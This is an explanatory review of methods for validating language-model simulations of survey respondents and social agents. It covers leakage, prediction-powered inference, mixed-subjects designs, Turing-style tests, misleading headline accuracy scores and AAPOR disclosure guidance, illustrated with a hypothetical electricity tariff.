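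The gap between the two scores may partly reflect memory. The tasks come from classic studies, so a model could recall the published result in the knowledge test without understanding the situation. But telling GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation raised the score only from 0.45 to 0.52, which could be chance. Rewording the instruction that assigned agents their roles had a larger effect, producing scores from 0.22 to 0.59. Even with the best wording, the simulation score was well below the knowledge score.

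REFLEX also counts any difference, however small, as an effect in one direction or the other. A simulation that barely responds could therefore get the direction right or wrong by chance, and one that gets it right could still show an effect ten times too large. For the supplier, the safer conclusion is that asking a model whether neighbours' recommendations would spread the tariff may work better than simulating the neighbours. That forecast would still need testing, and it would not show how the tariff spreads.

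### Exploring mechanisms without predicting

Some simulations are meant to explain rather than predict. Schelling's segregation model, for instance, is useful because it shows what could be enough to produce a pattern. On this view, a simulation with language models could suggest explanations that nobody had considered, and it wouldn't need to match real data closely. Larooij and Törnberg accept a version of this defence, suggesting that such simulations may be most productive while researchers are still developing a theory.

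However, Schelling's model is convincing partly because it is simple enough that anyone can change a rule and see what happens. A language model's reasons for a decision are much harder to trace, so a simulation that uses one may produce segregation without showing which assumption was responsible. Larooij and Törnberg worry that these simulations could have neither the clarity of a simple model nor the evidence behind an empirical one.

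Exploratory work therefore still needs evidence about the simulation itself. Suppose the supplier's simulated neighbours talk to each other and the tariff spreads quickly. To claim that conversation caused this, the supplier should run the simulation again without conversation and check that the tariff spreads more slowly. It should also try agents that decide at random, as Itkin did, to check whether the program's own rules produce the result. The prompt must not tell agents to follow their neighbours, because they would then only be following an instruction. The result should also hold up under the kind of robustness audit that Ye and colleagues recommend, including a change of language model.

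In his work on the Phillips curve, Itkin changed only whether the model reasoned before deciding, and found that reasoning strengthened the correlation. The simple fitted rule made the mechanism visible. These results help explain how the simulated economy works, but showing whether real households reason in the same way would require evidence from households.

The same applies to the tariff. If the simulation passed all these checks, the supplier could say that recommendations between neighbours might be enough to spread the tariff. To say that they do spread it, the supplier would need to measure the step the explanation depends on, for example by offering the tariff first to randomly chosen households and recording how many of their neighbours then join.

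## What passing the tests permits, and correcting the remaining error

Suppose the supplier's simulation came within 3 points of the real surveys on ten earlier tariffs, and its results hardly changed when the prompt did. The supplier now wants to know how many households would support an eleventh tariff, which no real household has seen. Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies for using synthetic answers in research.

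| Strategy | What researchers do | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Validate, then simulate | Show that a simulation matches people on some tasks, then use it without people on others | Exploratory work |
| Simulate, then validate | Use a simulation to choose hypotheses or designs, then test those on people | Exploratory work, followed by a confirmatory study with people |
| Statistical calibration | Question some people, and use their answers to estimate and remove the error in synthetic ones | Confirmatory work, if its assumptions hold |

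Researchers use exploratory research to find ideas worth testing and confirmatory research to test a hypothesis they have already stated. Readers expect confirmatory research to provide statistical guarantees, such as reliable confidence intervals.

Researchers who validate first and then simulate differ in how far they go beyond the cases they tested. Some only change the number of rounds in a game they have already tested. Others propose simulating hard-to-reach minorities, people in the past, or respondents to questionnaires too long for anyone to finish. Simulation would be most valuable in these cases, but real answers to check it against are also hardest to get there. Success on ten tariffs makes success on the eleventh more plausible, but it doesn't establish an upper bound on the error. Better prompts and fine-tuning may reduce the error without establishing that bound.

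Researchers can make a firmer claim if they list all the tasks they care about and test a random selection. Suppose the supplier is considering five discounts, four time windows and five contract lengths, which gives 100 possible tariffs. If it surveys real households about 20 of these, chosen at random, the simulation's average error on the 20 is an unbiased estimate of its average error on all 100. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Manning and Horton that works this way, using one random set of tasks to choose the prompts and another to measure accuracy. The estimate remains unbiased even if the model has memorised some of the tasks. But it covers only the average error across the listed tariffs, so the error for any particular tariff could be much larger.

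Using simulations only to plan human experiments, as in the earlier example of ten messages, is less risky. With a poor simulation, researchers waste a study or miss a good idea, but they don't put a false result into the literature. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish both how they used simulations to choose designs and the human results, so others can learn how reliable such choices are.

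### Two conditions for replacing real answers

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, work out when researchers can put a model's output in place of real measurements without any correction. They treat the model as a black box and arrive at two conditions:

- No leakage: the model's training data do not overlap with the tasks used to test it.
- Harmless errors: the model's errors leave the quantity that the researcher wants to estimate unchanged.

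Telling a model to ignore information from its training data does not prevent leakage. GPT-4o completed 344 of 10,000 descriptions of congressional bills word for word, and 330 when instructed to disregard anything later than each bill's introduction.

Which errors are harmless depends on the quantity being estimated. For a share, the average error must be zero. For a difference between groups, the average error must be the same in both groups. The simulation described earlier overstated support by 14 points at both discounts, so it was useless for estimating support but exactly right about the effect of the discount. A simulation can also be right about a share but wrong about the difference between groups. Here, half the households rent and half own their homes.

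| | Real support | Synthetic support | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 44% | 47% | +3 |
| Owners | 48% | 45% | −3 |
| All households | 46% | 46% | 0 |
| Owners minus renters | +4 points | −2 points | −6 |

The errors average zero and the total is exactly right, but the gap between the groups has shifted by 6 points and changed direction. Each group is within the supplier's tolerance of 3 points. A tolerance for each group therefore allows an error up to twice as large in the gap between them.

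The same reasoning applies to a regression with synthetic answers as the outcome. The bias in each coefficient equals the coefficient from regressing the errors on the same variables. In this example, regressing the errors on home ownership gives −6. Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model could safely replace real answers in every possible analysis only if it made no errors. A model can make some errors and still be safe for a single analysis, but checking this requires real answers, and a researcher who has enough of them may not need the simulation.

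Highly accurate labels don't guarantee valid estimates either. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) examines the common practice of labeling documents with a language model and then using a regression to relate the labels to other variables. For instance, the labels might record whether a social media post contains hate speech, and the regression might compare posts by men and women. In the paper's artificial data, 90% of the labels were correct, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Hullman and colleagues put the bias at roughly 30%. These figures would differ for other data.

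For example, suppose 60% of owners and 40% of renters support a tariff, and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong. If every wrong label marks an owner who supports the tariff as an opponent, or a renter who opposes it as a supporter, both groups end up at 50% and the 20-point gap disappears. Even if the errors fall on supporters and opponents at the same rate, the shares become 58% and 42%, and the gap shrinks to 16 points. As with larger synthetic samples, labelling more documents doesn't remove the error.

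Ludwig and colleagues found similar problems in real data. They had five OpenAI models, each with nine prompts, label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, then related the labels to the company's later share returns. The size of the estimated relationship, and sometimes its direction, depended on the model and the prompt.

### Correcting an average with a small human sample

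Statistical calibration accepts that synthetic answers contain errors, and measures those errors on a random sample of people. The best-known version is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for predictions from any machine-learning system. It starts from an identity:

Average real answer = average synthetic answer + average of (real answer − synthetic answer)

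This is true of any population, however bad the synthetic answers are, because they cancel out. The supplier can estimate the first term on the right very precisely by generating thousands of answers. Only the second term requires people, and a random sample is enough to estimate it:

Corrected average = average synthetic answer of N households + average of (real answer − synthetic answer) for n randomly chosen households

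Suppose the supplier simulates 5,000 randomly chosen households, and 58% of them support the eleventh tariff. It also surveys and simulates another 200 randomly chosen households. Among these 200, real support is 47% and synthetic support is 60%. The average error is therefore 13 points, and the corrected estimate is 58 − 13, or 45%.

The same calculation can be written as 47 + (58 − 60). The simulation suggests that the 200 surveyed households are slightly keener on the tariff than households in general, so the method lowers their figure from 47 to 45. If the simulation overstates everyone's support by the same amount, the error cancels out when 60 is subtracted from 58. The synthetic answers can therefore be badly wrong on average and still be useful, as long as they indicate which households are keener than others.

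The correction also makes analytic flexibility less dangerous, because every prompt leads to an estimate of the same quantity, and a bad prompt only makes the estimate less precise. The requirement about leakage is weaker too, since the model's training data may include any number of published polls as long as it excludes the answers in the correction sample.

Egami and colleagues' version, design-based supervised learning, allows some households a higher chance of selection than others. If the supplier surveys one in ten pensioner households but one in twenty others, each pensioner household's error counts half as much in the correction. The supplier must know every household's chance of selection, and none of these chances can be zero. In tests on 18 datasets of labelled text, the method had low bias and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

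### A weight that guards against poor predictions

If the synthetic answers say nothing about which households are keener, the difference between 58 and 60 is just noise, and adding it makes the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

Corrected average = real average in the sample + λ × (synthetic average outside the sample − synthetic average in the sample)

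A weight of 0 ignores the synthetic answers, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the weight that makes the estimate most precise. In terms of the correlation between people's real and synthetic answers, it is:

λ = correlation × (standard deviation of real answers / standard deviation of synthetic answers) / (1 + n/N)

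If the correlation is 0.5 and both sets of answers are equally spread out, the weight is 0.5 / 1.04, or 0.48. The supplier's estimate is then 47 − 0.48 × 2, or about 46%.

Researchers don't know the true correlation, so they estimate the weight from the human sample. If that sample is large enough, the corrected estimate is at least as precise as one from the human data alone. This is less assured with only a few dozen people, because the weight is uncertain.

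### How much precision the synthetic answers add

We can express the gain as the number of people who would give the same precision without any synthetic answers. Using the best weight, Chen and colleagues' variance formula leads to:

Equivalent number of people = n / (1 − correlation² × N / (n + N))

With 200 people, 5,000 synthetic answers and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 200 / (1 − 0.25 × 0.96), or about 263. The standard error falls from 3.5 to 3.1 points. The next table shows how the gain changes with the correlation, assuming that real and synthetic answers are equally spread out.

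| Correlation between real and synthetic answers | Equivalent people, weight of 1 | Equivalent people, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 109 | 202 |
| 0.2 | 122 | 208 |
| 0.3 | 139 | 219 |
| 0.5 | 192 | 263 |
| 0.7 | 313 | 378 |
| 0.9 | 833 | 904 |

The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so weak predictions add almost nothing. With a weight of 1, they make the estimate less precise, and at a correlation of 0.2 the supplier would lose the equivalent of 78 of its 200 interviews. Generating more answers hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number would raise the equivalent from 263 interviews to only 267.

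The correlation between individual people's real and synthetic answers is often low. It averaged about 0.2 for Peng and colleagues' digital twins. If an interview costs $5 and a synthetic answer costs one cent, 5,200 synthetic answers cost $52. At a correlation of 0.5, they replace 63 interviews worth $315. At 0.2, they replace only 8 interviews worth $40, so the supplier would do better to spend the $52 on more interviews.

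The predictions don't have to come from a language model. In Wang's European study, a regression on demographics predicted individuals' answers much better than two small language models did. A supplier with last year's survey could train a regression on it and use those predictions instead.

Calibration works better for labelling text than for simulating people. Ludwig and colleagues tested it on samples of 5,000 congressional bills, with human topic labels for only 250 bills in each. The corrected intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and the estimates were more accurate on average than those from the 250 human labels alone. Trained readers can usually agree on whether a bill concerns health or defence, but people with the same profile may behave very differently. Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* gives the example of women aged 66–70 with similar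 weight, the same ethnicity and no special diet. Their actual intake in one day ranged from roughly 500 to 2,500 kilocalories, and no model could predict each woman's intake from that profile.

### Experiments with human and synthetic participants

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference to experiments. It treats human responses as the standard and language-model predictions as additional observations that may be informative. It also shows how to choose the number of each for a given budget.

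According to Hullman and colleagues, its application to moral dilemmas combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted ones. The resulting estimate was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone, so ten predictions for every human decision increased the effective sample size by less than 13%. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. A gain of this size could still be worth having in a study of a small effect, where each participant is expensive.

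In an experiment, the supplier would correct the average answer for each discount and then subtract one average from the other. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software that can weight each condition separately, in case the model predicts reactions to a large discount better than reactions to a small one. The software can also use predictions of how the same person would answer under both conditions. The difference between these two predictions usually varies less from person to person than two separate predictions would, which makes the estimated effect more precise.

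Their worked example has a $5,000 budget, enough to survey 1,000 people. The software instead recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, which together are as precise as a survey of about 1,900 people. But the data are invented, and the predictions correlate with the answers at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, much higher than in the studies above. Researchers should measure the correlation in a small pilot before counting on such a gain.

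### Dividing human answers between fine-tuning and correction

Researchers can also use human answers to fine-tune a model, which may improve its predictions but leaves fewer answers for the correction. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026). They estimated three averages: Americans' daily energy intake, their rating of their standard of living compared with their parents', and their rating of how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They generated answers in four ways, using four small models, and corrected them with 100 people's answers. The errors below are percentages of the true average, averaged over the three questions.

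| Source of synthetic answers | Error without correction | Error with a weight of 1 | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographics | 56% | 11% | 4.3% |
| Prompt with a persona based on earlier answers | 51% | 9% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the same survey | 35% | 7% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuning on other survey questions | 86% | 19% | 3.5% |

The correction greatly improved the estimates, but mostly because it used answers from 100 people. The average of those answers alone would have been almost as good. The best weights for the synthetic answers averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates relied mainly on the human answers. On average, they were as precise as estimates from 101 to 107 people alone, and the largest gain on any question was 14%. With a weight of 1, they were only as precise, on average, as estimates from 57 to 68 people. Better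 models may add more, since the ones tested were small and date from 2025 or earlier.

Krsteski and colleagues took 1,000 human answers from the diet survey and tried using between 10% and 80% of them for fine-tuning and the rest for the correction. The error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. Larger shares for fine-tuning gave bigger gains in precision, but also more error and less predictable results. This makes sense because the correction depends on an average error that is harder to estimate from fewer people. They recommend reserving most human answers for the correction. The best split may differ elsewhere, since this comparison used one survey.

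If researchers use the same answers to train a model and to correct its predictions, they underestimate its errors, because a model predicts the data that trained it better than it predicts new data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this makes the confidence intervals too narrow. To avoid this, Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose dividing the people into several parts, training a model on all but one, measuring its errors on the part left out, and repeating this for each part. Every answer then contributes to both training and correction. The estimates were consistently more precise than with a fixed split, but researchers have to train several models instead of one.

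*Beyond the Mean* (2026) interprets the study by Krsteski and colleagues as evidence that prompting, fine-tuning and correction complement one another. Correction changes an estimate but not the synthetic answers, so 58% of the simulated households in the supplier's dataset still support the tariff. The original error therefore remains for anyone who uses those households to study pensioners or to simulate conversations between neighbours. For researchers who want a model that can answer follow-up questions, Krsteski and colleagues recommend using all the human answers for fine-tuning.

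### Correcting differences between groups

Correcting the average for a whole population can worsen the estimate for one group. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated answers in the diet survey to match the corrected average, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. The error fell in six of the seven groups they examined.

In the earlier example of renters and owners, the average error is already zero, so an overall correction would change nothing and the gap would still be wrong by 6 points. The supplier has to survey people in both groups and correct each group separately, which takes many more interviews. With 100 renters and 100 owners, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points using only the human answers, and about 6 points with a correlation of 0.5 and 2,500 synthetic answers in each group. Both are too large to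 detect a real gap of 4 points.

For this purpose, simulated answers need to correlate with real ones within each group. If a simulation has every owner support the tariff and every renter oppose it, its answers might correlate fairly well with real answers across the whole population. But they don't vary within either group, so they add nothing to an estimate of the gap between owners and renters.

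### Where the correction fails

Researchers have to draw the human sample from the population they are studying and ask it about the question they want answered. Suppose the simulation overstates support by 13 points in the supplier's own town but by only 5 points in a neighbouring one. If the supplier subtracts 13 points in both, its estimate for the neighbouring town will be 8 points too low. The correction can also be wrong when opinions change after the survey, or when the supplier uses answers about the first ten tariffs to correct a simulation of the eleventh.

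Researchers can sometimes adjust for differences between the surveyed people and the target population. Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Guerdan and others that combines weighting with a model of the answers, and remains valid if either the weights or the model is right. But weighting can't account for unmeasured differences, and nobody knows each person's chance of joining an opt-in panel. Any bias left in the human survey therefore carries over into the final estimate.

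Even when all the assumptions hold, they guarantee good results only over many studies, not in each one. An estimate of the simulation's error from a sample of 200 can be off by several points by chance. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers who have collected enough answers to estimate the error reliably would be just as happy with those answers alone. Many probably would be if adding the simulated data brought gains of only 10 or 15%.

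Researchers cannot estimate the error without any human answers. Ludwig and colleagues reject two assumptions that researchers might make instead of collecting them. The first is that the errors are negligible, which researchers would have no way to check. The second is that different models and prompts make independent errors, so that agreement between them counts as evidence. Models share much of their training text, so five of them could agree while all overstating support for the tariff by 10 points.

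A researcher could also treat the model's output as the object of study. The results would then be correct by definition, but they would describe only a particular model and prompt, and the model's next release might give different results.

In most cases the answer is to collect a small human sample. Ludwig and colleagues found that 125 to 250 human labels helped substantially in their simulations. For the supplier, 200 interviews about the eleventh tariff would give a margin of error of about 7 points even without a simulation. But nobody can go back and interview voters from 1950 about a question that pollsters didn't ask at the time, so researchers can use a simulation of those voters' answers only as a source of ideas to check against other historical records.

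## Convincing answers and headline scores that are not evidence

Researchers who collect no human sample often argue that their simulation is realistic because its answers read like human ones, it behaves as theory or experience suggests, or it scored highly in an earlier study. A simulation can meet all three criteria and still produce badly inaccurate data.

Suppose one of the supplier's synthetic households says about the overnight tariff: "We'd probably switch. He's on lates, so the car's just sat there from ten anyway. What happens to the daytime price, though?" The answer is specific and believable, but a language model can write equally convincing answers whether 20% or 80% of real households would switch.

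*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* points out that role-playing methods mainly aim for coherent language, which means staying in character, giving sensible reasons and avoiding obvious contradictions. Simulating a person faithfully also requires decisions that reflect stable preferences, incentives and the limits of human thinking. Readers can see that the language is coherent and can easily assume that the decisions are realistic too. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* adds that people can overrate the factual and analytical quality of text that is fluent, assertive or authoritative.

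### Tests in which people judge the output

In a Turing test, people try to tell a machine from a human by what each writes. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used a three-party version, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a language model at the same time, then decides which is the person. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) extended the idea to group discussions in a preregistered experiment, where participants compared real Reddit conversations with ones generated by GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers present people's failure to spot generated text as evidence that a simulation is valid.

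Critics have long objected that the Turing test is too easy because human judges are fallible. For validating survey data, the test would be inadequate even if judges could always tell human text from generated text. Suppose 46% of households support the supplier's tariff, but the supplier assembles a sample of genuine comments in which 80% come from supporters. Judges couldn't tell from the wording that the sample is misleading, because people wrote every comment.

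Judges who compared one comment from this misleading sample with one from a fair sample could beat chance only by guessing that the more favourable comment came from the misleading sample, and they would then be right 67% of the time. But to know to guess that way, they would need to know that real support is below 80%, which is what the supplier is running the survey to find out. A simulation with exactly the right level of support could also fail the test because its spelling was too good. Argyle and colleagues sensibly made indistinguishable text only one of their four criteria.

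Believability ratings are a looser test, in which evaluators read or watch what simulated people do and judge how lifelike it seems. In a 2023 study that Hullman and colleagues describe, evaluators ranked the believability of several designs for simulated agents, along with responses written by people. Such a ranking can show which design seems most lifelike to the evaluators. But they can compare the agents only with their own expectations, so they may favor an agent that fits a stereotype. They might find a real household unconvincing if it turned down an obvious saving because nobody could face the paperwork.

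*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* accepts believability as adequate evidence for brainstorming, prototyping and showing that a simulation can produce some phenomenon. It objects to using believability to justify exploring situations nobody has observed. Agents that seem consistent in a short transcript may also drift over a longer simulation or react unrealistically to incentives.

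### Agreement with theory, experts and the model's own reasons

Some researchers compare simulated behaviour with a theory instead of with people. In a study reviewed by Hullman and colleagues, Brand and colleagues varied the price of a good and found that GPT's demand generally fell as the price rose, as economic theory predicts. They also considered it promising that demand did not fall at every step, because this left room to discover something new about people. The comparison can't count against a simulation if both agreement and disagreement with the theory count in its favour.

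Most theories also predict only the direction of an effect. Suppose real support for the tariff falls from 60% to 40% when the supplier reduces the discount, while simulated support falls from 95% to 5%. Both results agree with the theory, but the simulated effect is 4.5 times as large as the real one. For theories of rational choice, close agreement can even be a sign that the simulation is unrealistic, since language models often follow these theories more closely than people do.

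Experts can judge whether results look right, which is called face validity. For example, Ahnert and colleagues checked by eye whether simulated answers followed the main trends in public emotion during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such checks can help catch gross errors. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues recommend several in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026), their report for a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). For instance, if a model fills in the party of each person in a US survey, the parties should be fairly evenly split overall, with women, younger people and minorities leaning Democratic.

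The synthetic respondents that Smith tested for Pew exaggerated differences between groups. An expert who expects those differences could easily mistake the exaggeration for realism, so even a simulation that made almost every young woman a Democrat could pass an expert's check. The expert and the model may also have learned from the same published surveys, in which case their agreement would not be independent evidence. Rothschild and colleagues themselves warn against relying on surface plausibility or stereotypes, and recommend including at least some human respondents for comparison.

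A model can also explain its answers. In one study of trust games, researchers checked whether a model's stated beliefs and intentions were consistent with its decisions, which measures whether two pieces of generated text fit together. A language model can give equally sensible reasons for accepting the tariff and for rejecting it, so its reasons can't show which answer real households would give.

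*Answering the persona, not the person* builds each synthetic respondent from a real participant in the European Social Survey, then compares how well the same personal attributes predict the human's answers and the model's. It interprets the synthetic answers as judgements based on cues in the description. If so, a simulated pensioner who rejects the tariff because "at my age you stick with what you know" may be giving a fair account of how the model reached its answer, while real pensioners' decisions may depend much less on their age.

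Explanations are more useful as hypotheses. Binz and colleagues turned a strategy that a language model had described into a separate model of human thinking, then tested how accurately that model predicted people's behaviour. The supplier could start with a simpler test. If its synthetic households say they would switch because of the price, it can change the price and see whether their answers change. This would test the explanation of the simulated answers, but the supplier would still need to test whether it applies to real households.

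### The computational Turing test

Generated conversations have passed tests with human judges, but this may only show that the judges miss a lot. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) therefore used classifiers and measures of language. The study had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to real social media posts in the style of particular users. The data covered 250 X users, 492 users of a Reddit politics forum, and 59 groups of similar Bluesky accounts, with 20 replies for each user or group.

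The researchers measured three things:

- Detectability: how often a classifier could tell real replies from generated ones, where 50% is chance.
- Similarity of meaning: how close each generated reply was to what the user had really written, where identical texts score 1.
- Distinguishing features: which aspects of style, emotion and topic differed between real and generated replies.

When the prompt contained a description of the user, a common method in such simulations, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies lowered its accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. The description itself hardly helped, and fine-tuning had mixed effects. After further optimisation, the classifier was still right about 70–80% of the time.

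Emotional tone remained one of the clearest differences. Correcting one difference could make another more important. At first, hashtags and emojis helped identify the generated replies on X, but in the improved versions average word length became the main clue on all three platforms. The 70-billion-parameter model did no better than much smaller ones. Models with extra training to follow instructions were easier to detect than those without it.

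In the last stage, each model generated 20 candidate replies to every post. The researchers selected either the reply closest in meaning to the real one or the reply that a second classifier scored as most human. The table gives the median similarity in meaning.

| Platform | Prompt with a description of the user | Improved prompt, closest in meaning | Improved prompt, most human in style |
|---|---|---|---|
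| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

The replies that seemed most human were further from what the users had said than replies from the simpler prompt. Selecting the most human-seeming candidate and selecting the one closest to the user's real reply led to the same choice only 5–10% of the time, when chance alone would give 5%. Tuning a simulation until it sounds human could therefore make its content less accurate. Researchers also couldn't select the closest candidate in a new study, because that requires the real reply.

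These detection rates may not apply to current models, since all nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier and eight are small. The similarity scores are also hard to judge without knowing how similar two people's replies to the same post would be. The study gives good reason to distrust human judgements of realism, but a classifier can't replace a comparison of the answers themselves because, as with survey records, text that it easily detects can still contain the right opinions.

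### How to read a score of 90%

A single high number can be as persuasive as a well-written answer. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), the Colgate-Palmolive study mentioned earlier, reports that its method achieved "90% of human test–retest reliability". The 57 surveys had 9,300 participants in total. Each survey described a different product and asked people to rate how likely they were to buy it from 1 to 5.

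Language models asked for a rating from 1 to 5 tend to choose the middle of the scale. The researchers gave GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash a person's demographic details and the product description, and had it answer in words instead. An embedding model then measured how similar the answer was to five reference statements, one for each rating. The more similar the answer was to a statement, the higher the probability the method gave to that rating. For example, it might give an enthusiastic answer a 30% chance of being a 4 and a 50% chance of being a 5.

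The headline figure is a ratio of two correlations:

Score = correlation between simulated and human product averages / correlation between the product averages of two human groups

Maier and colleagues estimated the second correlation by repeatedly splitting each survey's participants into random halves and comparing the halves' average ratings, rather than by surveying anyone twice. A score of 90% therefore means that the simulated averages agreed with one group's averages nearly as well as another group's averages did. Before division by the second correlation, the correlation between simulated and human averages across the full surveys was 0.72, so the simulated averages account for about half of the variation in human averages between products (0.72² is 0.52).

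Like human repeat agreement, the denominator isn't a strict upper limit. Suppose the averages of the two human groups correlate at 0.64. A simulation that reproduced every product's true average exactly would correlate at 0.8 with either group, because only one side of the comparison would contain sampling noise. It would score 0.8/0.64, or 125%. A method that scores 90% may therefore be further from perfect than it seems.

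The score also doesn't measure how well the method predicts purchases. The products were hypothetical concepts, so the study had no sales to predict. The score doesn't measure accuracy for individual customers either, or even whether the ratings are at the right level. Three of the researchers' own tests show how misleading the score can be on its own. In the table, distribution similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the real and simulated cumulative shares, so 1 is a perfect match.

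| Test | Headline score | Distribution similarity | Average rating (human: 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o chooses a number, product described in text | 89.6% | 0.36 | 2.96 |
| GPT-4o answers in words, product shown as an image | 90.2% | 0.88 | 3.77 |
| Gemini answers in words, product shown as an image, no demographics | 15.5% | 0.91 | 3.94 |

The first two tests have almost the same headline score, but the average rating in the first is a full point too low. The third has the most accurate distribution but is almost useless for ranking products. People gave nearly every product an average close to 4, so a simulation that gave every product similar ratings around that level would match the distributions well. A company choosing between products needs an accurate ranking, while one estimating how many people say they would buy a product needs an accurate distribution.

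Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and acknowledge that they don't know how well the statements would work on others. The simulated averages varied more between products than the human ones did, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 compared with 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers suggest that this wider spread could help companies tell good ideas from bad ones, because people tend to be too positive in surveys. The spread could equally be exaggerated, and only sales data could show which explanation is right. The researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs, which developed the method, so independent tests would be valuable.

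Still, the new method outperformed a conventional statistical model that the researchers trained on half of the surveys and tested on the rest. The new method scored 88% without any training on survey answers, while the statistical model scored 65%. The statistical model had people's demographics and each product's category, price level and source, but not the product's full description, so the language model seems to have drawn useful information from the description. Maier and colleagues propose using the method to screen early ideas before testing the best ones on people, and the evidence supports that use.

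### What researchers should disclose

Readers can interpret a score like this only if they know how the researchers produced it. Rothschild and colleagues set minimum disclosures for studies in which AI acts as a respondent, conducts interviews or analyses data:

- what the AI did, in plain language
- whether people checked its output, and how
- how many people answered the survey
- which data are synthetic

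The task force advises against reporting the number of AI instances, which depends on technical details and is a poor indicator of quality. If a supplier combined 5,000 synthetic answers with interviews of 200 households, it should report 200 human respondents, not a survey of 5,200. Words such as "poll", "survey" and "participants" should refer only to data from people. The task force also says that synthetic responses can't have a margin of error, though it recognises that statistical calibration can produce one for an estimate that combines synthetic and human answers.

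AAPOR's *Call for Comments* proposed including these rules about wording in the association's ethics code. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) is the version that members amended in June.

For studies that others may want to reproduce, the task force recommends disclosing much more, including the model version, dates of use, prompts, settings, code, known biases and any data used for fine-tuning. It urges journals to require this. Researchers who use a commercial platform may be unable to find out some of these details, and should then say what is unknown and why.

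The minimum disclosures cover whether anyone validated the data, but they don't require any particular kind of validation. In the task force's example of a suitable statement, researchers reviewed the model's specifications and the distribution of its answers, and the statement links to earlier validation work. A company could follow this example even if its review consisted of an expert deciding that the answers looked right. Readers also need to know which human data the researchers used, whether they held those data out, and how well a simple baseline would have done.

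### Gallup's staged validation

The polling company Gallup is limiting its uses of a simulation while testing it. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by Marlar and Ritter, describes a partnership with Simile, the company that three members of Park's team co-founded. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's randomly recruited panel gave in-depth interviews. Simile's method builds digital twins of these members from their interviews and survey answers, and Gallup compares the twins' answers with the panel's.

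Gallup has ruled out using simulated answers for its published population estimates or in place of people in its tracking research. It is considering them for tasks such as testing draft questions and finding hypotheses. In the first tests, distributions for the general population were close enough to justify continuing, particularly on topics similar to those in the interviews. Marlar and Ritter give no figures, so outsiders can't yet judge how close the distributions were.

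The next stage will test five things:

- how much accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics
- how much additional information about each person helps
- whether the twins reproduce known differences between groups
- whether accuracy depends on the question format and answer scale
- how quickly predictions deteriorate as the world changes

Any of these tests could show that the twins are unsuitable for a particular use, which makes them much more informative than another demonstration of realistic answers. The last test is especially useful to companies that buy a set of digital twins and plan to use it for years. Gallup has a commercial interest in the outcome, and Marlar co-chaired the AAPOR task force, so Gallup's promise to publish any limitations it finds will matter.

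### Questions to ask about a claim of accuracy

- Which people's answers did the researchers use for comparison, and how did they recruit those people?
- Does the score concern averages, individuals, stated intentions or actual behaviour?
- If the score is a ratio, what is in the denominator, and what was the result before the division?
- What would a simple guess, last year's survey or a regression have scored?
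- Did anyone choose the prompt, model or settings using the same data, or could the model have seen the results in training?
- How large are the errors for the groups and quantities that matter to the decision?
- How much does the result change with another reasonable prompt or a newer model?
- Who paid for the test, and did they publish the failures too?
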